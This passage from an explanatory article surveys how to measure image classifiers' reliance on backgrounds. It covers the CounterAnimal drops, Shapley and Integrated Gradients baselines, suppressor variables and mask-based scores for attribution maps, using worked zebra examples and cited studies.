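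Noise measures reliance on grass only indirectly. Speckle may disrupt a classifier that ignores grass, so a low RFS could reflect sensitivity to noise in the background. Speckle might also barely affect a classifier that relies on the overall colour of a large lawn, because the noise averages out and the lawn still looks green. Moayeri and colleagues checked that the size of the region was not driving their results by repeating the analysis with the total amount of noise held equal.

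### CounterAnimal and what remains without the background

Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal dataset for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), using unedited wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelling the backgrounds by hand. It covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs in common settings and 5,926 in less common but plausible ones. They used it mainly to test CLIP models, which classify a photograph by finding the class name that matches it best.

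One such model classified 97.6% of polar bears correctly on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures the figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Every one of the 21 CLIP models did worse in the uncommon settings, by between 9 and 30 points:

| Model | Common setting | Uncommon setting | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M data | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
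| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data generally had smaller drops. More training data without better filtering did not reliably reduce the drop.

The first model in the table has the largest drop partly because Wang and colleagues used it to build the test. They kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds, then labelled the background where it did best "common" and the one where it did worst "uncommon". The drops for other CLIP models are more informative, since nobody chose the photographs to fit their mistakes. The selection also makes it hard to compare CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifiers mostly had smaller drops, but a test built around the mistakes of one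 of them might have favoured CLIP.

A more basic objection to reading the drop as a measure of reliance is that the background may not be its only cause. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animals, put them on plain grey and enlarged them to fill the frame. If the background were the only cause, the drop should have fallen to about zero. It fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and stayed at about 10 for the version trained on DataComp. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the animals in the uncommon settings are harder to recognise. They may be further away, partly hidden or in an awkward pose.

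The 6.5 points that disappeared for OpenAI's model are only a rough estimate of the background's effect. Enlarging the animals also removes differences in size, which could account for some of the improvement. But a vulture among branches is harder to cut out neatly than one against the sky, and poor outlines could keep the drop artificially high. The method also needed the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify, and in a check on 100 Waterbirds images, it chose something other than the bird five times. None of this seems likely to explain a drop of 10 points that hardly changes when the background is removed, so the objection still holds.

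*Concept Regions Matter* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in common settings and 46.6% of those in uncommon ones, but the paper attributes similar shares to the background, 6.2% and 7.3%. These shares come from the paper's own attribution method, so they cannot independently confirm what the classifier uses. If the method wrongly credited the animals, errors caused by the background would look rare.

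The same paper introduces COVAR, a test in which an image-editing model gave objects from 33 ImageNet classes 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. These drops are measured against the original photographs, so they include the effect of any damage from editing. In a supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, people rated the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. Severe damage is therefore unlikely, but the ImageNet-9 results showed that a classifier can lose accuracy on an edited object that people recognise easily.

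### A zebra in four settings

In a hypothetical test, someone cuts out 100 zebras and pastes each onto a new stretch of grassland, a street and plain grey. A fourth set shows the same grassland without zebras. The three sets with zebras have similar editing marks because even the zebras on grassland were pasted onto a new background.

| Image | Answers of "zebra" |
|---|---|
| Zebra on grassland | 95% |
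| Zebra on a street | 70% |
| Zebra on grey | 80% |
| Grassland alone | 40% |

Moving the zebras from grassland to a street lowers the classifier's score by 25 points. This is good evidence that the background affects the classifier's answer, because the zebras are the same. It doesn't show whether the grass was helping the classifier or the street was hindering it.

The grey images help to separate the effect of the grass from the effect of the street. Accuracy is 15 points lower on grey than on grassland, which suggests that grass helps the classifier, and another 10 points lower on the street, which suggests that the street misleads it. Both interpretations assume that grey is neutral. A classifier that has never seen an animal on flat grey may do badly for that reason alone, so other plain backgrounds are worth trying. If the classifier labels zebras on the street as "tram" or "parking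 meter", the street is probably the cause of those errors.

The classifier labels 40% of images of grassland alone as "zebra", so grass is sometimes enough. If it never labels an empty grey image "zebra", then adding grass to that image raises the rate by 40 points, while adding grass behind a zebra raises it by only 15. The other 25 points are overlap, where either the zebra or the grass would have been enough. Because of this overlap, adding the 80% for the zebra alone to the 40% for the grass alone overstates the rate for both together, giving 120%.

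The object and the background can also act jointly. Suppose instead that accuracy was still 95% for zebras on grassland, but 30% for zebras on grey and 5% for grassland alone. Removing the grass would then lower accuracy by 65 points and removing the zebra would lower it by 90. These drops add up to 155 points, more than the original 95, because most of the accuracy depends on having both. There is no single correct way to divide that shared part between them. Xiao and colleagues found real images that a classifier got right as a whole, but got wrong both from the background alone and with the object on a random background.

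Accuracy can show a joint effect of object and background even when their contributions to the score add, because it only records whether the correct class scores highest. For example, if the "zebra" score starts at 0, the stripes add 3, the grass adds 2, and the strongest rival class scores 4, the classifier answers "zebra" only when both are present. Recording the scores as well as the answers is useful because it shows that the contributions add.

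CLIP may represent a scene roughly as the sum of its object and its background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 scenes by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared the model's internal vector for each scene with the sum of its vectors for the object and the background. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.82 for a CLIP model and 0.91 for the newer, related model SigLIP 2. It was 0.72 to 0.75 for comparable networks trained on ImageNet labels. In models like CLIP, vectors for unrelated photographs already point in broadly similar directions, which raises the similarity, so the addition is only approximate.

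A change of background can also affect how sure a classifier is. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied the margin, the difference between the two highest class scores. They swapped the backgrounds of bird images between land and water, with swaps to another background of the same type as a control, and found that the margin depended on the background. This matters for a system that passes its least certain images to a person. With a threshold meant to keep 80% of the Waterbirds images, the share kept from the worst-affected combination of bird and background was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share, depending on the model.

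### How wrong the background is

A street and a rocky hillside are both unusual places for a zebra, but one may mislead a classifier more than the other. To study this, Bersch and colleagues measured how far a background is from an object by comparing the weights that ten classifiers use to compute their class scores. They treated two classes as close if their weights were similar. They then erased the objects from 1,137 photographs and pasted in objects from classes at every distance from the original object's class.

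In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily along this scale as the scenes became less similar. All the images compared were pasted, so the effect of pasting itself should largely cancel, much as it does in the background gap. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and, in a separate set of 30,000 images, for how sharply its edge stood out. This makes it less likely that visible edges explain the whole effect.

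Most of the average decline in accuracy came from natural scenes. In scenes of human surroundings, accuracy more often rose as the object became less related to the scene. Distances based on the meanings of class names or on a dictionary's hierarchy of words also gave differently shaped curves. Scales based on several networks trained without class labels gave the same steady decline, which eases the worry that a scale taken from classifiers is bound to predict how classifiers behave.

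*ContextShift* (2026) found a different pattern in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Its main test covered 30 classes, including zebras, and rated backgrounds by how often they appear with each object in ordinary photographs. In scenes with several objects, detectors did best when the new background had no particular association with the object, and worse when the two appear together more often. Replacing the background mostly made detectors miss objects rather than report false ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks and scales, but a tester shouldn't assume that a more typical background always helps.

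Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of a vision transformer to understand its errors. In some of them, many patches of the image still indicated the correct object, but the final answer was wrong. A rule that used the patches again to choose the answer raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed. Finding evidence for a zebra inside such a network therefore doesn't show that the evidence determined its answer.

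### Large multimodal models

Large multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, differ in how they use backgrounds. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that masking out the background raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%. Masking removes both distractions and useful context, and the net effect evidently depends on the model.

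Another test is to remove an object from an image and ask the model whether it is there. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object with a different one, so the right answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5 still answered yes 63% of the time, Gemma 3 50%, and three sizes of Qwen3-VL between 27% and 35%, with the smallest Qwen model doing best. These figures alone don't show that the scene caused the errors, because some models say yes too readily whatever the picture shows.

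Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, added a control for that habit. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked 40 models with downloadable weights whether the object was there. They then asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. For a zebra, the two questions might be "is there a zebra?" and "is there a toaster?", both about the same empty savanna. Reliance on the scene is the difference in error:

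$$R = P(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - P(\text{wrong about the unrelated object})$$

A model that always says yes gets both questions wrong and scores zero. Erasing the object could still leave traces that reveal it. To check for effects of the editing itself, the researchers made similar but harmless edits, which changed two models' answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

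The most useful result is that, across 18 models, those that relied more on the background in edited images also more often reported absent objects that the scene suggested in unedited photographs, even after allowing for their general tendency to say yes. This partly answers the objection that artificial images only show how a model handles artificial images. Accuracy on ordinary questions was a poor substitute for measuring reliance, since the models' ranking by errors about random objects was almost unrelated to their ranking by errors about objects that the scene suggested.

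Mohammad and Younis also measured how much models rely on misleading text pasted into the image. The models most affected by text were not generally those most affected by the scene. The correlation between the two effects was −0.34, with an uncertainty range from −0.76 to 0.20. A tester who has measured a model's reliance on one cue therefore still has to measure its reliance on the others.

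## How the calculation of an attribution map divides credit between object and background

In the hypothetical test with four sets of pictures, the classifier gave the label "zebra" to 95% of the zebras on grassland, 80% of those on grey and 40% of the pictures of grassland alone. An attribution map has to reduce results like these to one number for the zebra and one for the grass, so anyone who computes a map must choose how to split the credit when either alone would have produced the label, and what to put in place of a region treated as missing. These choices can move credit from the object to the background even when the photograph and the classifier stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of such assumptions.

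### Shapley values

Shapley values are a common way to split the credit. They come from a 1953 paper in game theory about dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a photograph, the players are regions. Start with an empty picture, add the regions one at a time, and note how much the output rises with each. The rise depends on the order, so a region's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order. For region $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ regions, this works out as

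$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are present.

With a zebra and grass there are only two orders. Suppose again that the classifier never answers "zebra" for an empty grey picture. If the zebra comes first, it adds 80 points and the grass then adds 15. If the grass comes first, it adds 40 and the zebra then adds 55. The zebra's value is the average of 80 and 55, which is 67.5, and the grass gets 27.5. The two values add up to 95 because the calculation subtracts half of the 25-point overlap from each. With dozens of regions there are too many orders to try them all, so software samples some at random.

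### Stripes and grass that always occur together

A missing region can be filled with grey or by averaging over values from other images, but averaging causes problems when object and background are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through the simplest case, with two abstract features that can stand for stripes and grass. Half of all images have both features and the other half have neither. The classifier outputs 1 if there are stripes and 0 otherwise, and does not use the grass.

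To explain an image with stripes and grass, we need four values of $v$. When neither feature is known, $v$ is the average output, 0.5. When both are known, it is 1. It is also 1 when only the stripes are known, since nothing else affects the output. When only the grass is known, the value depends on how we fill in the stripes. If we fill them in from matching data, we use only images with grass, all of which have stripes, so the value is 1. If we fill them in independently of the grass, we draw from all images, half of which have stripes, so the value is 0.5.

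| | Filled in from matching data | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$(stripes) | 1 | 1 |
| $v$(grass) | 1 | 0.5 |
| $v$(stripes and grass) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to stripes | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| Credit to grass | ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25 | ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |

Both columns sum to 0.5, the difference between this image's output and the average. Filling in from matching data gives the grass credit even when the correlation is imperfect. If stripes and grass agree in 95% of images, the grass gets 0.225 and the stripes get 0.275.

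### The case for each convention

Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling. A classifier's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the scene itself, so they ask how the output would change if somebody set one input by hand and left the others alone. This is very close to what reliance means here, since a classifier that ignores grass does not rely on it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model never received body mass index, but filling in removed features from matching data gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the features the model used. In a second test, they ranked the features behind loan applicants' predicted risk of default, then set each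 feature to its average value, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling than when it came from matching data.

The argument against independent filling is that it creates impossible inputs. It pairs stripes with bare ground even when the two never occur together, and nobody knows how a classifier will behave on images so unlike its training data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as "dog". If black pixels stand in for missing regions, the explanation of a dog photograph will partly reflect that tendency. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even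 for a linear model.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often this goes wrong in a case with a known answer. They generated records with 20 features that normally agree, made outliers by flipping the first five, and trained a detector that found every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations failed when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Explanations that filled in from matching data failed far less often.

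Frye and colleagues' other experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex entry. The two versions made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet with independent filling the credit for sex fell to zero in the second. The researchers count this as a failure of independent filling, because the second network can keep the same bias by relying on other entries. But that network had presumably stopped using the sex entry itself, so zero credit is correct for that entry but would mislead someone who wants to know whether the predictions carry information about sex.

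Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, which seems right. In their simulation of a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, filling in from matching data recovered more of the true genes. A biologist wants to know which genes drive the response and has little interest in which of several correlated genes one model happened to use.

Filling in features from matching data can't show whether a classifier uses stripes or grass when the two always appear together. The method gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic data, which Frye and colleagues present as an advantage. In the example above, a classifier that uses only grass would give the same output for every image as one that uses only stripes, so both would get 0.25 for stripes and 0.25 for grass. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise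 that sets features by hand but stays among realistic inputs. This can't distinguish the two classifiers either if no realistic image has stripes without grass.

Independent filling can distinguish them if the classifier behaves sensibly on the odd images it creates. Cut-out zebras on streets raise the same worry, and the same kind of control helps. It also helps to check which convention a program follows. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for models built from decision trees, fill in independently by default.

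### Positive credit for a region that lowers the score

Averaging a feature's effect over the different orders in which features can be added may hide the fact that it raises the score in some orders and lowers it in others. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, trained a network on dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to every dog image, 30% of the cat images and no bird images. Adding the marker raised the "cat" score when little of a cat was visible, perhaps because the marker counted against "bird", but lowered the score when most of the cat was visible.

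The researchers compared Shapley values with the least core, another idea from game theory, which divides credit so that no group of regions gets much less than the score it produces by itself. If the cat alone scores higher than the cat with the marker, the cat must get nearly all of that higher score, which leaves little or nothing for the marker. For most of 100 cat images, Shapley values gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

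Natural images showed the same pattern. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire when much of the rest was already visible lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, compared with 0.85 from the least core. Nagarajan and colleagues picked regions whose effect changed direction in this way, so their examples don't show how common the problem is. The fire does raise the score when little else is visible, so 3.60 is not a miscalculation, but it doesn't imply that covering the fire in the full photograph would lower the score.

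### Black stripes on a black baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated derivative by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which is usually black. If the baseline is black, that difference is zero for black pixels, such as those in a zebra's stripes, so they get no credit however much the classifier depends on them.

A classifier with three pixels shows how much the baseline can change each pixel's credit. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the "zebra" score is the brightness of a white-stripe pixel, minus that of a black-stripe pixel, plus that of a grass pixel. In the photograph, the three brightnesses are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5. Because the score is linear, Integrated Gradients calculates each pixel's credit by multiplying its weight (+1, −1 and +1, respectively) by its brightness minus the baseline brightness.

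| Baseline | White stripe | Black stripe | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| White | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The grass gets a third of the credit, none of it or a negative amount, depending on which blank picture the photograph is compared with. No row contains an error, because each one divides up the difference between the photograph's score and the score of the blank picture used in that row.

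*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the effect on a real network, Inception V4. With a black baseline, the map of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because a black image usually gives an output near zero, so the map can be read as dividing up the whole output. But a value that looks empty may carry meaning. The 2020 article compares the black baseline to using zero for a missing blood-sugar reading, when a real reading of zero would be fatal.

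A baseline of any other single colour also gives no credit to pixels of that colour. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this but favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Stripes would probably get more credit as a result, and a smooth lawn less. A baseline of random noise can match a pixel by chance, so a stable map requires averaging over many such baselines.

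Expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), instead uses real images from the dataset as baselines and averages the results, so no colour is ruled out in advance. The attribution then depends on which images are used. If nearly all of them show similar grass, the grass in the photograph differs little from the baselines and will tend to get little credit, even if the classifier depends on it. That may suit someone asking why the classifier answered "zebra" and not "gazelle", but it would mislead someone worried about whether the classifier will recognise zebras on roads.

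### Replacing snow with something that looks like snow

LIME's default mean-colour fill can fail to remove anything. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph of a husky in snow, using the ready-made Inception v3 network. They divided the photograph into 11 regions, kept only the one LIME scored highest, and filled the other 10 in two ways.

| Image | Probability of "Eskimo dog" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
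| Unmodified | 83% | Eskimo dog, 83% |
| Ten regions in their mean colours | 77% | Eskimo dog, 77% |
| Ten regions in black | 9% | Siberian husky, 59% |

The 77% and the 59% belong to different classes, so the 77% should be compared with the 9% for "Eskimo dog". Filling regions with their mean colours lowered the network's score by only 6 points, although this was supposed to remove ten of the 11 regions. The result with black counts against the explanation that the one remaining region was almost enough, though the black shapes may also have misled the network. Sokol and Flach point out that mean colours preserve much of the picture, including edges wherever neighbouring regions differ in colour. The choice of fill also changed LIME's explanation, and the two highest-scoring regions swapped places when the researchers used black.

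*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) measured how much filling regions of an image in various ways changed the probability of a network's top class. Mean colour behaved unlike all the other fills, including random colours, and its effect depended on the size of the regions. Small regions are often nearly uniform, so filling them with their mean colour changes little. The paper advises against using mean colour as a fill.

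Sokol and Flach doubt LIME's snow finding because snow filled with its mean colour still looks like snow. Their objection concerns how LIME computes a map, and it doesn't settle what the wolf classifier used, which Ribeiro and colleagues had tested separately. If anything, this fill should make LIME give snow too little credit, because the classifier's output barely changes when the snow is filled.

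### The baseline also decides which method wins

Tests of which map is most faithful may not settle these disputes, because two of them, Deletion and Insertion, also need a baseline. Deletion, a popular test, replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blank picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the Deletion metric on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking changed considerably with the baseline, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a baseline that suits it.

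Even for a linear classifier, the attribution map that scores best in a test provably depends on how the test changes pixels. Replacing a pixel with black removes its weight times its brightness from the output, so the best map ranks pixels by that product, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's brightness, so the best map ranks pixels by weight alone, as a gradient map does. For example, if a black pixel has a large positive weight, replacing it with black leaves the output unchanged, but adding noise to it can change the output a lot.

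Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because it mostly measured how quickly a map made the image recognisable to the network again. About 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on.

Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removes information and still leaves the image looking normal to the network, but none of the existing baselines they tested did both. A program that paints in plausible scenery would not solve the problem for a husky on snow, because it would replace both the dog and the snow with snow. Like other ways of filling in from matching data, it fails because the background is still there after the replacement.

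One proposed baseline is an image generated for each network to bring the activity in its second-to-last layer close to zero. It gave a better compromise between the two evaluation criteria than the other baselines, but one criterion was how far the baseline lowers the class scores, which is close to what the image was designed to do. Until there is a better answer, it makes sense to compute maps with at least two quite different baselines and publish both, stating the fill and the division into regions. A region that ranks high only with a black baseline needs another test, such as a change of background, before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

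### Backgrounds that cancel out the lighting

A background can help a classifier even when it is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It lets a model cancel noise in another feature that does predict the label.

Take one pixel on the object and one on the background. The object pixel is the sum of a signal $s$, which is +1 for a zebra and −1 for anything else, and the lighting $l$, which is +1 on a bright day and −1 on a dull one. The background pixel shows the lighting alone:

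$$x_{\text{object}} = s + l, \qquad x_{\text{background}} = l$$

Half of the images show a zebra and half show a bright day, independently of each other. Any rule based on the background pixel alone gets 50% right. A rule based on the object pixel alone can get 75% right, because that pixel equals 0 both for a zebra on a dull day and for another animal on a bright day. Subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel gives $x_{\text{object}} - x_{\text{background}} = s$, which always matches the label. The best classifier therefore gives the two pixels weights of equal size and opposite sign.

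A gradient map, which ignores the sign, would show both pixels as equally bright. Shapley values depend on the weather:

| | Object pixel | Background pixel | Output | Credit, filled in independently (object, background) | Credit, filled in from matching data (object, background) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, bright day | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Zebra, dull day | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

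Integrated Gradients with a baseline of average brightness gives the same numbers as independent filling. For a photo taken on a dull day, all the credit for a correct "zebra" prediction goes to the background. Filling in from matching data doesn't solve the problem, because it still gives the background half the credit.

The classifier relies heavily on the background, but a table of classes against backgrounds would not reveal this, because it would show bright and dull days equally often for both classes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analysed a similar two-feature case for a range of explanation methods ("XAI" is short for explainable AI) and found that many popular ones give credit to the suppressor.

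*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested whether this carries over to neural networks. Its images are 64 pixels square and show T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T appears in one corner or an L in the opposite one. In the others, the shape multiplies the noise instead of adding to it, or it moves and rotates, or both shapes appear and the class depends on whether they match in brightness. The background is plain noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the shape reveals some of the noise inside it and can act as a suppressor.

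One study applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of classifier and counted credit as correct only if it fell on the shapes. In most cases the methods did worse on smoothed noise than on plain noise. For the moving shapes and the two-shape task on smoothed noise, a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the classifier, beat nearly all of them. No method was best on every task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to handle suppressors, did well on the simplest task but worse on most of the others. Classifiers with similar accuracy could also have very different maps.

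The comparison between plain and smoothed noise is imperfect because the shapes were fainter on smoothed noise in every task except the one with two shapes. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the shapes until the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. Fainter shapes could account for some of the credit given to the background. But on the simplest task, a linear classifier got 100.0% right on smoothed noise and only 89.7% on plain noise, despite the fainter shapes. This suggests that it was using neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise.

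### Does credit to such a background mislead?

Clark and colleagues define a feature as important only if it has a statistical connection with the label, and they argue that people usually expect a map to show this. A doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted may conclude that the tissue is a sign of disease, or that the classifier is broken, and both conclusions could be false. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world has no effect on the thing the classifier predicts, so brightening the ground, for example, doesn't change whether a zebra is there.

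However, the map is supposed to describe the classifier, and this classifier does use the background. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. In the example, suppose that an animal other than a zebra stands in bright light while a shadow falls on the ground behind it. The object pixel is 0 and the background pixel is −1, so the classifier outputs "zebra". A map that gave the background no credit would not show the cause of this error to someone trying to fix it.

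Clark and colleagues object that tests of faithfulness favor maps that credit suppressors, so the tests can't be used to show that this credit is right. The objection holds if the aim is to learn about zebras. But someone auditing a classifier wants to measure what it relies on, and by that standard the credit is faithful. A person misreads the map if they see a bright background and assume that the classifier treats the background as a sign of a zebra.

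The map alone can't rule that reading out, but testing the model on images of the background without the animal can help. If the model uses grass as a cue, empty grassland will raise the "zebra" score. If it uses lighting as a suppressor, the lighting will also change the score on empty scenes, but equally for scenes that used to contain zebras and scenes that didn't, so the model's predictions will be no better than chance.

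## Scoring an attribution map against the outline of the object

The usual way to score an attribution map is to lay the object mask over it and measure how much of the attribution falls inside the mask. This requires no further runs of the classifier and summarizes thousands of heatmaps in one number. But the score measures the map's quality only if the classifier uses the object, and people usually compute maps because they don't know whether it does.

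### Four scores and one photograph

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest point. That point counts as a hit if it lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the classes.

The share of attribution inside the mask takes in the whole map. If $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero, and $M$ is the object mask, then

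$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} A_p}{\sum_{p} A_p}$$

Intersection over union measures how closely two shapes match. One version takes the highest-scoring pixels in the attribution map, as many as there are pixels in the object, and divides the area they share with the object by the total area the two cover together. A perfect match scores 1.

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, divide the average attribution of a pixel outside the object by the average inside:

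$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{out}|}\sum_{q \in P_{out}} A_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{in}|}\sum_{p \in P_{in}} A_p}$$

where $P_{out}$ and $P_{in}$ are the pixels outside and inside. Low values mean that the credit is concentrated on the object.

If a zebra fills 4,000 of a photograph's 10,000 pixels and receives 60% of the attribution, the share inside is 60%, compared with 40% for a map that gives every pixel the same score. Each zebra pixel has on average 0.015% of the total and each background pixel 0.0067%, so attribution per pixel is 2.25 times higher inside than outside. $\mu$ is therefore 1/2.25, or 0.44, compared with 1 for a uniform map.

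The intersection over union can't be calculated from these figures, because it counts pixels and ignores how high their scores are. If the zebra covers 4,000 pixels and 2,400 of the 4,000 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the intersection over union is 2,400/5,600, or 0.43. Picking 4,000 pixels at random would give about 0.25.

The share inside is hard to compare between photographs because zebras come in different sizes:

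| | Zebra's share of the pixels | Share of attribution inside | Attribution per pixel, inside ÷ outside | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle distance | 40% | 60% | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Close-up | 70% | 60% | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Far away | 5% | 30% | 8.1 | 0.12 |

The distant zebra has the lowest share of attribution inside its outline, but its attribution is by far the most concentrated. In the close-up, a uniform map would have put a larger share inside the outline than the real map did.

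### Why a blob in the middle is a necessary comparison

Using a uniform map as the baseline corrects for the size of the object but not for its position. Photographers usually put animals near the middle of the frame, so a method that always highlighted the middle would score well without using any information about the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by always choosing the centre of the image in the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs in 20 classes, the centre scored 69.5%. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an established attribution method, scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, on one of their networks, and the gradient map scored 78.6%. The problem is smaller on COCO, where many photographs contain several kinds of object. The centre scored only 27.7% there, and LRP scored 32.5% on the same network.

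For scores that use the whole map, the baseline should be a soft, centered blob about as wide as the method's usual highlights. If the zebra in the worked example stands in the middle of the image, such a blob might easily put 65% of its weight on the animal, more than the real map's 60%.

Some objects also stand out from their surroundings, and a method may highlight whatever stands out. An audit of mammogram classifiers, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), therefore includes a control map that subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the X-ray from a lightly blurred one. The control map highlights small conspicuous spots without running a classifier. For zebras, an edge filter would do the same job because stripes have many edges.

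### What the ratio looks like for six animals

Lapuschkin and colleagues computed $\mu$ on the PASCAL photographs for a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, using LRP for the maps. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises the local textures of the whole picture and applies a linear classifier to the summary. LRP starts from the class score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides the amount it receives among its inputs according to what they contributed, so the total stays the same.

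| | $\mu$, neural network | $\mu$, Fisher vectors | Average precision, neural network | Average precision, Fisher vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.17 | 0.61 | 80.8% | 45.9% |
| Cat | 0.21 | 0.34 | 81.1% | 59.9% |
| Cow | 0.22 | 0.38 | 61.1% | 47.6% |
| Dog | 0.18 | 0.31 | 76.2% | 42.3% |
| Horse | 0.28 | 0.40 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Sheep | 0.13 | 0.25 | 74.0% | 49.6% |

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the animal above those that don't. The Fisher vector classifier's maps gave more credit to the surroundings for all six animals. Its highest ratio among the 20 classes was 1.08, for boats, where the maps highlighted the water.

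The horse row shows that a class average can hide a classifier's reliance on the background. The Fisher vector classifier recognized horses nearly as well as the neural network did, and its ratio for horses, 0.40, is lower than its ratio for birds. Yet Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it relied heavily on a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs. The ratio probably looks ordinary because not every horse photograph has the tag.

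The study used bounding boxes instead of outlines, so "inside" includes any grass visible between a horse's legs. It also reports higher ratios on ImageNet, which it attributes partly to boxes that covered less of the object. Ratios from datasets annotated differently are therefore not comparable.

They read a high $\mu$ as a sign that the classifier uses a lot of context, but this depends on LRP being right. They tested LRP on the Fisher vector classifier by adding noise to image regions, starting with those that had the highest LRP scores. The classifier's score fell faster than when they chose regions in random order. Beating random order is only weak evidence that LRP is right, but the test doesn't depend on the bounding boxes.

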